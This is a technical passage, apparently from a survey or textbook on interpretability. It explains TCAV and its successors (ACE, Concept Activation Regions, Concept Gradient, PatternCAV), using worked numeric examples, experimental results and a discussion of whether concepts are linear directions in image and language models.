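Eₕ may also lack the concepts that matter most. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that human and machine concepts overlap only partly. They suggest that the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol came from a pattern that human players had not thought of. Other researchers have since extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. TCAV can test only concepts that someone can supply examples of, so even if every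 concept an analyst tests scores low, the network may still rely on one that has no name yet.

### The algorithm

Suppose the question is whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". Let f(x) be the activations of input x at the chosen layer, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit, the class score before the network converts it to a probability. TCAV then has eight steps:

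1. Collect a probe set, consisting of pictures of striped things and an equal or similar number of random pictures. They need not come from the network's training data.
2. Run these pictures through the network and record f(x) for each. In many image networks the layer is a grid of width *w*, height *h* and *c* channels, which the analyst flattens into one vector of *w* × *h* × *c* numbers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It finds weights **w** and a constant *b* such that **w**·a + b is positive for the activations *a* of striped pictures and negative for the others, as far as possible.
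4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, v = **w**/|**w**|.
5. For each zebra photograph x, calculate the conceptual sensitivity, which is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV: S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))]/ε as ε goes to 0. This equals ∇h(f(x))·v, the gradient with respect to the activations multiplied by the CAV.
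6. Count the zebra photographs with S(x) > 0 and divide by the number of zebra photographs. The result is the TCAV score.
7. Repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times.
8. Use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a correction for testing more than one hypothesis.

Testing a concept does not change the network, and an analyst can test a new concept the same day they think of it, even years after training.

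*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that the accuracy of the linear classifier (step 3) indicates whether the network encodes a concept, while the sensitivities (step 5) indicate whether the prediction uses it. The accuracy is worth checking before reading the score, because a classifier that can barely recognise the concept gives a CAV that represents it poorly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies above 96% for "striped" at every layer tested in a ResNet-50, but only 60–75% for clinical concepts in a network that classifies skin lesions.

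### Four zebras

A layer with two activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the classifier's boundary is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 1. The CAV is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Four zebra photographs have these gradients:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
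| C | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. For photograph A, a step of 0.01 along the CAV adds 0.006 to the first activation and 0.008 to the second, which raises the logit by about 0.004.

Photograph B's sensitivity is close to zero. If a different batch of random pictures turned the CAV by 16 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivities would be 1.0, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6, and the score would be 1. Scores can vary a good deal between runs in practice, so one run is not enough.

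### The significance test

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both sets are random. A step in a meaningless direction should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it, so the scores of meaningless CAVs should average about 0.5. With *n* runs, an average score of T and a standard deviation of *s*, the test statistic is

t = (T − 0.5) / (s/√n).

Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, in their case two, so 0.05 becomes 0.025. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test and was removed. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

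In a later version of the test, Nicolson and colleagues use 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained to separate two sets of random pictures. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and require p < 0.01. The random CAVs' scores often average close to 0.5, but comparing with their actual scores is safer than assuming that average. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested the concept "dog" on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and found that most scores for unrelated classes were close to 0.5, which supports using 0.5 as a rough reference point.

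A statistically significant score can still be unimportant. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and are tested against 0.5. With 30 runs, t is 0.8, which is far from significant, but with 500 runs it is 3.4, which is clearly significant. Because the analyst chooses the number of runs, the size of the score should be reported along with the test result.

The test also cannot show whether a CAV represents the concept it is named after, because the runs usually share the same concept pictures and differ only in the random ones. If all the striped pictures happen to show fabric, fabric influences every CAV, and 500 runs will give consistent results without revealing the mistake.

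### Relative TCAV

Related concepts tend to have similar CAVs. Pictures of brown hair and black hair both differ from random pictures mainly by showing hair, so their ordinary CAVs may capture little about colour. Relative TCAV instead trains the classifier on one concept against the other. The resulting vector points from black hair towards brown hair, and the remaining steps of TCAV are unchanged. With three textures, the analyst can train a classifier to separate striped pictures from a pool of dotted and meshed ones, then repeat this for the other two textures.

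The comparison is finer, but its result is easier to misread. Stripes can score high relative to dots because stripes raise the zebra logit or because dots lower it. Swapping the two concepts also reverses the vector, so a score of 0.75 for stripes over dots means 0.25 for dots over stripes if no sensitivity is exactly zero. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) therefore recommend relative scores for finding the most relevant concept in a set, rather than for determining whether a concept is relevant at all. Many of the original TCAV results are relative scores.

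### Where TCAV stands on the four properties

**Scope.** The TCAV score is a global summary of local derivatives. Each derivative applies only to a small neighbourhood of one photograph's activations, and the score summarises the class by counting the derivatives' signs across its photographs. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), TCAV linearly approximates only the part of the network after the chosen layer, and makes a new approximation for each input. How much of the network a method approximates is separate from how many inputs its explanation covers.

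TCAV represents a concept linearly, as a direction, but does not assume that the model is linear. In the example, the gradient differs between photographs, which could not happen if the rest of the network were linear. Other researchers represent concepts as regions or curves.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1 when the network beyond the chosen layer is linear. If h(a) = **w**ₖ·a + b, where **w**ₖ holds the weights for class *k*, the gradient is **w**ₖ for every photograph, so every sensitivity equals **w**ₖ·v. This applies to the last hidden layer of many image networks, including ResNet and Inception, where a single linear layer produces the logits. A score of 1 at that layer is no evidence that the network consistently relies on stripes to classify zebras, because photographs of teapots would give the same score.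 A score of 0.75 from one CAV, however, shows that the network beyond the chosen layer is nonlinear.

**Monotonicity.** The score uses only the signs of the derivatives, and each sign applies only to a tiny step. The score therefore doesn't distinguish weak effects from strong ones. If photograph A's gradient were a hundred times larger, its sensitivity would be 40 and the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues mention using the size of the sensitivities instead, but they prefer the fraction because it is easy to interpret. Schnoor and colleagues note that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept with no effect on any photograph would score 0, which normally indicates a negative influence.

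Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn. Its logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12 on real test images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for genuine melanoma classifiers, but its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the median for the genuine ones.

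TCAV tests one concept at a time and does not measure interactions between concepts. It also has no counterpart to completeness, so scores for stripes, hooves and grass do not add up to the zebra logit. Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the concept that drives it is missing from the list.

Testing concepts separately does not isolate them, either. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score absorbs the contributions of the concepts correlated with it. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes and a class that depended only on whether a picture contained a striped triangle. When colours, shapes and textures were independent, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In another version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red,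 and "red" also scored highly because its CAV partly encoded "triangle". The network probably wasn't using redness, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles.

### Stripes, arms and aprons

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were classes the networks had learned to predict. Their example pictures came from existing datasets and an image search engine.

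Many of the results agreed with common sense. "Striped" mattered for zebras, "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. Earlier researchers had noticed a similar link when an image they generated to match a network's "dumbbell" class included an arm, and TCAV quantified it.

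Other results pointed to bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", as other researchers had suspected from individual images. The racial concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, while stripes affected the class "zebra" in earlier layers.

These findings are illustrations, and some have more than one explanation. Both red and green scored highly for fire engines, which Mucsányi and colleagues take as a sign that the training photographs came largely from countries with red or green fire engines. But a CAV learned from green pictures may also respond to grass and trees in the background, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Similarly, pictures of women may differ from the comparison pictures in clothing or setting.

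Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by using them to sort pictures. When they sorted pictures of stripes with the CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. This result is reassuring about the method but a little worrying about the concept, because it shows how easily a CAV includes things that merely accompany the concept it is named after.

Agreement with common sense is weak evidence that a method works, since a method that only reported what people expect would agree too. Tests with a known answer are better evidence. Kim and colleagues ran one with captioned photographs. In a harder test, Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four clinical features of skin lesions, using training images matched on the other features. They then checked whether TCAV ranked the right feature first. It did for 11 of the 12 convolutional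 networks, the type on which Kim and colleagues had demonstrated TCAV, but for none of the four vision transformers, a newer type. A method that generates altered images and measures how the classifier responds passed the test for all 16.

### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV's main practical weakness is that, unlike attribution, it needs somebody to think of each concept and collect examples. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, tried to remove this need. Their method, ACE, takes pictures of one class and finds candidate concepts as follows:

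1. Cut each of 50 pictures into 15, 50 and then 80 pieces. Small pieces tend to capture colours and textures, and large ones capture parts or whole objects.
2. Enlarge each piece to the network's input size, fill the remaining space with grey, and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Group pieces with similar activations into 25 clusters. Keep the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures.
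4. Treat each remaining cluster as the examples of a concept and calculate its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. The most important concept for basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them. An analyst with a list of obvious concepts would probably have tested the ball and might never have thought of the jersey.

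They also tested whether people could recognise the clusters as concepts. Participants were more reliable at seeing which pieces belonged together than at agreeing on a name for them. Shown six images, the thirty participants picked the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled ones. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

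To test the importance of concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 validation images. Removing the top five caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They also pasted pieces from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these images correctly. This is good evidence that the network relies on the pieces, and it suggests that their arrangement matters little for some classes.

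ACE also has limitations. It finds only concepts that occupy a patch of the picture, so it would miss the sepia tint that makes a photograph look "retro", a case where attribution also fails. It can return near-duplicates, such as separate clusters for calm, wavy and shiny sea. It also uses TCAV's scoring, including the reliance on signs. TCAV and ACE are both still in use, and *FastCAV* (2025) presents a faster way to compute their CAVs that leads to similar explanations.

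## Is a concept a straight direction in the network?

TCAV represents "striped" as a single direction in a layer's activations. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) separates two assumptions behind this: that a flat boundary divides examples with the concept from those without it, and that the concept's examples are similar enough for one vector to capture most of what they share. Conceptual sensitivity also requires that a small step along the vector make any photograph's activations more striped.

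### A concept that no line can separate

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. The concept examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other examples at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear classifier needs w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b to be positive for the concept examples and negative for the others. Adding the two conditions for the concept examples gives 2b > 0, and adding the two for the others gives 2b < 0, so no line separates the two groups. The difference between the groups' averages doesn't give a direction either, because both averages are (0, 0).

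The layer still encodes the concept perfectly. The product h₁·h₂ is 1 for every concept example and −1 for every other example.

If the class score is also h₁·h₂, the network relies only on the concept, but TCAV fails to detect this. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. One such line separates (1, 1) from the other three and gives the CAV (0.71, 0.71). The gradient of the class score is (h₂, h₁), so the conceptual sensitivity is 1.41 at (1, 1) and −1.41 at (−1, −1). If the class consists of these two points, the TCAV score is 0.5, which normally indicates no influence.

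*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how a concept could fail to be a straight direction in practice. If a network places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a line can separate any one species from the other three, so a linear final layer can classify all four correctly. But no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Training rewards the network only for separating species, not for putting tigers and zebras on the same side of a line.

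### Replacing the direction with a region

Crabbé and van der Schaar keep TCAV's probe set but let the boundary curve. They assume only that examples with and without the concept form different clusters, however many clusters there are. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are. Their usual choice is exp(−γ²|h − h′|²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls.
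2. Define the concept density at a point as its average closeness to the concept examples minus its average closeness to the other examples.
3. Train a support vector classifier with the same kernel. It weighs a point's closeness to selected examples, so its boundary can curve and the concept's region can have several separate parts.
4. Count the inputs of a class that fall inside the region and divide by the size of the class. This is the TCAR score.

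In the example, with γ = 1, the density is about 0.48 at both concept points and −0.48 at the other two. It is positive exactly where h₁·h₂ is positive, so the region is two opposite quarters of the plane.

The density also connects concept-based explanation with feature attribution. It is a function of the input, so an analyst can apply Integrated Gradients or another attribution method to it and map the pixels that make a picture count as striped. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments, these maps had correlations below 0.25 with ordinary Integrated Gradients maps for the class, so they contained different information.

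### Replacing the direction with a function

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, represent the concept as a function g, which returns how strongly the concept is present in a set of activations. They obtain g by fine-tuning a copy of the network on concept labels, so it can be nonlinear. If f is the class score, the Concept Gradient is

CG = (∇g · ∇f) / |∇g|².

The method measures how fast the class score f changes as the concept g changes. With a single activation, this rate is f′/g′, the slope of the score divided by the slope of the concept. With many activations, different steps can raise the concept by the same amount. One step might change only an object's colour, for example, while another changes its colour and shape. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest step, which runs along ∇g. At the current slope, raising g by one unit takes a step of ∇g/|∇g|², and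 the dot product of this step with ∇f gives the formula, ∇f·∇g/|∇g|².

In the example, f and g are both h₁·h₂, so both gradients are (h₂, h₁). Their dot product is h₁² + h₂², which is also |∇g|². The Concept Gradient is therefore 1 everywhere except at the origin, where both gradients are zero. This is correct because the class score rises by one unit for each unit of the concept. If the class score were 3h₁·h₂, the result would be 3, and if it depended only on a third activation, the result would be 0.

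| Method | At (1, 1) | At (−1, −1) | Result for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV with the CAV (0.71, 0.71) | Sensitivity 1.41 | Sensitivity −1.41 | Score 0.5 |
| Concept Activation Regions | Inside the region | Inside the region | Score 1 |
| Concept Gradient | 1 | 1 | Average 1 |

When the concept is a direction v, g(h) = v·h and its gradient is v everywhere. The formula becomes v·∇f/|v|², which has the same sign as TCAV's conceptual sensitivity, so both methods give the same TCAV score.

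The method also has limitations. The shortest step depends on the units of the activations, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the representation. A flexible g, like a CAV, can also learn whatever else appears with the concept in the training pictures.

### What the 2022 experiments measured

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared their scores with TCAV's on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds. People had labelled the concepts in each dataset. For each class-concept pair, the researchers calculated both scores at the last hidden layer and compared them with the true share of examples in the class that show the concept.

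| Dataset | Concepts | Correlation for regions | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Loops, curves, vertical and horizontal lines | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | Four categories used by cardiologists | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 112 visual attributes | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV missed the link between curves and the digit 2, and linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black. The curved classifiers were also much more accurate than linear ones at recognising the concepts in new examples, especially in deeper layers.

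The accuracy result is good evidence that straight boundaries fit many of these concepts poorly. The correlations are weaker evidence, partly because the two scores measure different things. TCAR measures whether a concept is present in a class, while TCAV tries to measure whether the network uses it. A TCAR score does not depend on the part of the network after the chosen layer, so replacing that part with random weights would leave the score unchanged. The benchmark also measures presence, so a method that counted the human labels would get a perfect correlation without examining the network.

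Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts clearly connected to the classes, so it is reasonable to expect the networks to use them. For example, yellow wings are unlikely to raise a network's score for crows. But how often a concept appears in a class is still not the same as how much it raises the class score. The last hidden layer is also an awkward place to test TCAV because, as noted earlier, a single CAV may only be able to score 0 or 1 there, which cannot closely match a range of proportions.

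An appendix to the same paper describes a version that does address whether the network uses the concept. It treats the gradient of the concept density as a CAV that varies from point to point, and multiplies it by the gradient of the class score. In the four-point example, the result is positive at both concept points, as it should be. The correlations in the table are for the region scores, not for this version.

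Bai and colleagues trained a network to predict a weighted sum of two concepts, each a sine of one input, so the correct influence of each concept was known to be its weight. Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 to 0.066 for CAVs from three different layers. This is direct evidence that a curved concept can mislead TCAV, although the network had only two inputs.

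Their larger test used 112 attributes of birds. For each picture, they ranked the attributes by importance and checked how many of those labelled as present were in the top 30. Concept Gradient placed about 98% of them there in all three networks tested, compared with 61% to 73% for TCAV. (The paper's introduction gives a much smaller advantage of 6%.) Unlike a region score, Concept Gradient uses the class score, but the test again measures how well it finds concepts that are present.

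A variant of the method calculates the gradients for all concepts jointly, so each score describes a change in one concept while the others stay fixed. Suppose y = x₀ + x₁, and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Separately, the concepts score 1 and about 1.09. Jointly, they score −9 and 10, because y = −9c₀ + 10c₁. Both pairs of scores are correct, but only the joint scores hold the other concept fixed. On the bird pictures, the joint version found only 31% of the labelled attributes, compared with about 27% for a random ranking. But holding other concepts fixed is arguably closer to what people mean by the effect of one concept, so agreement with labels of which attributes are present is a poor way to choose between the versions.

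### In defence of straight lines

The four-point example depends on the layer having only two activations. If a third activation equals h₁·h₂, the concept examples move to (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) and the others to (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1), so a plane separates them. A network that relies on this product has to compute it somewhere, and the concept may well lie along a straight direction in a layer after that point.

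According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), training may also favour straight directions because networks are largely made of linear operations and can manipulate features along such directions more easily. Straight directions were enough even in Crabbé and van der Schaar's own medical example. They trained a network on patient records to predict deaths from prostate cancer, then tested whether it had learned the five grades that doctors use. A classifier with a linear kernel recognised the grades with 90% to 100% accuracy, although the grades were not among the network's inputs.

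When a layer has far more activations than there are training pictures, a linear classifier can divide almost any such set of pictures in almost any way, including at random. Separating the training pictures is therefore hardly evidence about the concept, and accuracy on new pictures is more informative. *Probing the Probes* trained linear classifiers on activations from a ResNet-50 for 148 objects, such as cars and horses, using 50 pictures with each object and 50 without. Every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly, but accuracy on new pictures averaged 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

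### Accurate classifiers that point the wrong way

Accuracy on new pictures can also be misleading. The same researchers took a classifier trained to recognise horses, collected pictures without horses that it wrongly labelled "horse", and used those pictures as the positive examples for a second classifier. Across the 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way still averaged 74% at detecting the original objects.

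The pairs of CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the overlap may be legitimate, because a cow mistaken for a horse also has legs and fur. But generated images for the "car" CAV contained vegetation and pieces of road. When the researchers put the objects on random backgrounds, average accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Editing the pictures may have lowered accuracy in other ways, but the size of the drop suggests that the classifiers depended heavily on backgrounds.

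A classifier may fail to find a concept's direction even when that direction is perfectly straight. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) explains one reason. For example, suppose the activations are (t + d, d), where t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and d is a disturbance, such as lighting, that varies widely and equally whether or not the concept is present. Adding the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). A classifier does best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which removes the disturbance, so its vector points along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the concept's direction.

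If the class score is the sum of the two activations, adding the concept raises it by 1. But the sensitivity along the classifier's vector is zero, so TCAV gives a score of 0. TCAV needs the direction in which the concept changes the activations, but the classifier was trained only to tell the groups apart.

Pahde and colleagues' alternative, PatternCAV, reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activations, it predicts each activation from the label:

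v = cov(a, t) / var(t).

For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, the disturbance averages out and leaves (1, 0), the correct direction.

One test used pairs of pictures with and without a concept, made for example by adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion. The change in activations within each pair gave a true direction for comparison. PatternCAV was closer to it than a standard CAV at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets. A second test used generated pictures of birds in which one part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class and the other parts were random. A trained network had to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. PatternCAV gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks, while standard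 CAVs did so in only one.

The new vector, PatternCAV, also helped to repair networks. In a VGG16 trained on skin lesions, 62% of the attribution fell on the added timestamp. Fine-tuning the network to ignore the timestamp reduced this share to 26% with PatternCAV, but only to 54–60% with the standard CAVs. In the other two networks, the differences were small.

PatternCAV still assumes a straight direction, so it fails in the four-point example, where the difference of averages is zero. It also needs disturbances to be equally common in both groups. In the generated birds, the other parts were random, so they averaged out. In ordinary photographs, cars often appear with roads, so the average of the car pictures includes the road. This is probably why PatternCAVs did no better than standard CAVs in *Probing the Probes*, with 54% accuracy on random backgrounds. More training pictures didn't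 improve their accuracy, because one picture of a car without a road barely changes an average over a hundred. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present, and PatternCAV for finding its direction.

Walker proposes another vector, based on pairs of examples on either side of the boundary between two concepts. In a small network for handwritten digits, this vector raised the target digit's score more than a CAV did in almost every case. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known direction, because the gradient raises a class score fastest and need not represent any concept.

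### One direction, or one for each kind of picture

Even a correct direction may hold only for the kind of picture it came from. *Do vision models know that three is three?* tested this in 46 image networks with ten concept changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty and young to old. Each concept appeared in several settings. Numbers, for example, appeared as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

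Within each setting, the researchers paired pictures that differed in the concept but had otherwise similar activations, and averaged the differences in activation to get a direction. They checked whether this direction matched the differences in other pairs better than it matched random differences. It did in 99.1% of tests within the same setting, but in only 52.2% of tests in a different setting.

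The results varied greatly between concepts. The change from dog to horse had a shared direction in 99.3% of tests across settings, compared with 94.6% for young to old, 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. The researchers suggest this is because a horse keeps its shape in a sketch, while three fingers and a handwritten 3 look little alike.

These percentages count statistically detectable matches, which can be weak. In CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, the change from two to three had a detectable match across every pair of settings. But the cosine similarity between the directions for raised fingers and dots was only about 0.1, which is close to perpendicular. Networks with stronger directions within settings tended to share them more across settings, so the problem may shrink as networks improve.

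TCAV is vulnerable to this problem because it usually learns a concept from one kind of picture and applies it to another. A stripe direction learned from fabric may not be the direction that makes a zebra more striped. The study did not test stripes, but one could use its method to check this by learning the direction from fabric and testing whether it separates striped from plain animals.

### Evidence from language models

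Much recent work on this question concerns language models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model's activations are the sum of one vector for each concept in the text. Adding a concept then moves the activations by the same vector, whatever else is present. The four-point example breaks this rule, because raising h₁ strengthens the concept when h₂ is positive and weakens it when h₂ is negative.

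Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The weak version has plenty of support, including evidence of directions for sentiment, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. The survey also lists counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, and numbers used in addition along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for today's language models, but adds that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

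TCAV can still find a concept activation vector (CAV) for "Monday" when the days of the week lie on a circle, because a straight line can separate Monday from the other six days. But a step from Thursday along the CAV leads into the middle of the circle, where there is no day, so the direction does not describe how to get from one day to another.

Whether a concept is a straight direction can also depend on how the analyst describes it. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when researchers instead used them to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. The model therefore had a straight direction for ownership but not for color, which depends on both ownership and whose turn it is. A piece is black if it is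 "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. This is the pattern of the four-point example, with ownership as h₁ and the turn as h₂.

A network could represent a rich set of concepts as straight directions, so limited capacity is a weak objection to the idea. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model represents features linearly from the claim that later layers can read them linearly. It proves that even if both hold, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The proof doesn't show that trained models use a straight direction for any particular concept.

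Much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. For TCAV, the important difference is between measuring a concept with a linear classifier and changing it by adding a vector. Lee and colleagues discuss a theory that unites the two, but its guarantees cover only a language model's last layer, and analysts often apply TCAV to earlier layers.

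### What would settle the matter

Experiments can show whether a particular concept is a straight direction in a given layer of a given network. The most direct test compares pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, as in Pahde and colleagues' timestamp test. If the concept is a straight direction, the activations should move the same way in every pair and setting, and the CAV should point that way too. The class score should then change as the conceptual sensitivity predicts. Such pairs are easy to make by adding a timestamp to a photograph, but it is much harder to remove a zebra's stripes without changing anything else.

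Choosing between TCAV and its nonlinear replacements requires testing them on networks whose use of concepts is known. Some networks should ignore a concept that appears in every member of a class, because region scores would wrongly count that concept as important. Others should rely on a concept with no straight direction, which TCAV would misjudge. Concept Gradient should pass both tests if its concept function is accurate, but Bai and colleagues' sine experiment covers only the second test, in a very small network.

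An easier check is to train a linear and a curved classifier on the same probe set and compare their accuracy on new pictures, including pictures from other settings. If the curved one is much more accurate, there is little reason to trust a TCAV score for that concept. If they are equally accurate, curvature is probably not the main problem, but the CAV may still represent the road instead of the car.

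## Does a class-wide score hold for single inputs?

Even if "striped" is a straight direction in a layer, a score for the class "zebra" may not hold for a particular zebra photograph. Kim and colleagues object that local explanations within a class can contradict each other. A defender of feature attribution can reply that an average over the class may not describe any single input. Kim and colleagues count an explanation as global if it is true for most inputs in a class, which leaves open the number and size of the exceptions.

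### What a TCAV score can hide

Suppose a class has 100 images, and the conceptual sensitivity is +0.01 for 60 of them and −5 for the other 40. The concept hardly matters for most of the images but counts heavily against the class for the rest. The TCAV score is 0.60, which suggests a mildly positive influence, while the mean sensitivity is (60 × 0.01 − 40 × 5)/100, or about −2.

The significance test would not detect this, because it changes the random pictures but not the class. If each new CAV produces similar sensitivities, every run gives a score near 0.60, and the test confirms a positive influence.

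Averaging the sensitivities themselves, rather than counting their signs, gives the large negative effects their due weight. But a mean of −2 still describes none of the 100 images, and very different classes can share it:

| Sensitivities of 100 images | TCAV score | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at +0.01, 40 at −5 | 0.60 | −1.99 | 2.01 |
| 50 at +2, 50 at −2 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
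| 100 at −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 90 at 0, 10 at −20 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The last two classes match on all three summaries, although the concept affects every image equally in one class and only a tenth of the images in the other. Their standard deviations differ (0 and 6), and a histogram would show the groups directly. Neither the standard deviation nor the histogram would show what the ten affected images have in common.

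The problem also affects explanations of image similarity. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) explains why a network treats a group of images as similar by averaging concept scores over every pair in the group. If the group mixes two kinds of image, the average could fit few of the pairs.

### Making feature scores global

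Feature attribution has the same difficulty when analysts use it to describe a whole dataset. The usual global summary of SHAP is the mean absolute value of each feature's scores, because the signed scores tend to cancel. For example, if a model contains the term 3x₁, with x₁ independent of the other features and equally often 0 and 1, the SHAP value of x₁ is 1.5 for half the inputs and −1.5 for the rest. The mean is 0, but the mean absolute value is 1.5.

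Averaging absolute values loses the direction of the effect. It also loses completeness, because the averages no longer add up to a difference in output. Rare effects become hard to recognise too. Suppose the baseline is a patient without a certain condition, and the condition adds 20 points of predicted risk for the 1% of patients who have it. Its mean absolute score is 0.2 points, the same as for a blood test that changes every patient's predicted risk by 0.2 points. A plot with one dot per patient would show the difference between the two.

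For photographs, even the average is meaningless, because the same pixel may show a stripe in one picture and grass in another. One alternative is to group similar heatmaps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced a procedure for this called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis):

1. Compute a heatmap for many images of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
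3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups that are closely connected internally and weakly connected to each other.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues of the similarity matrix's Laplacian, which suggests how many distinct groups there are, and inspect those groups.

Applied to an image classifier, this exposed a shortcut in the class "horse". About a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and the test data, carried a copyright tag, and the classifier treated the tag as stronger evidence of a horse than the horse itself. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test pictures had the tag too. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.)

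An average over the class would have mixed these pictures with the four fifths that had no tag. Clustering separates the two groups, but it does not measure how important any feature is to the whole class. It also groups heatmaps by where the relevance falls, so a person still has to identify what is in those places. A shortcut whose position varies between pictures would probably be harder to find than a tag that is always in the same place.

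Inspecting every cluster takes a long time when there are many classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) therefore extends SpRAy with a score for how cleanly each class's heatmaps separate into clusters, so that analysts can start with the most suspicious classes. A clean separation is only a reason to inspect the class, since a network may legitimately recognise horses from the side and from the front in different ways.

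### Separating the concepts in one prediction

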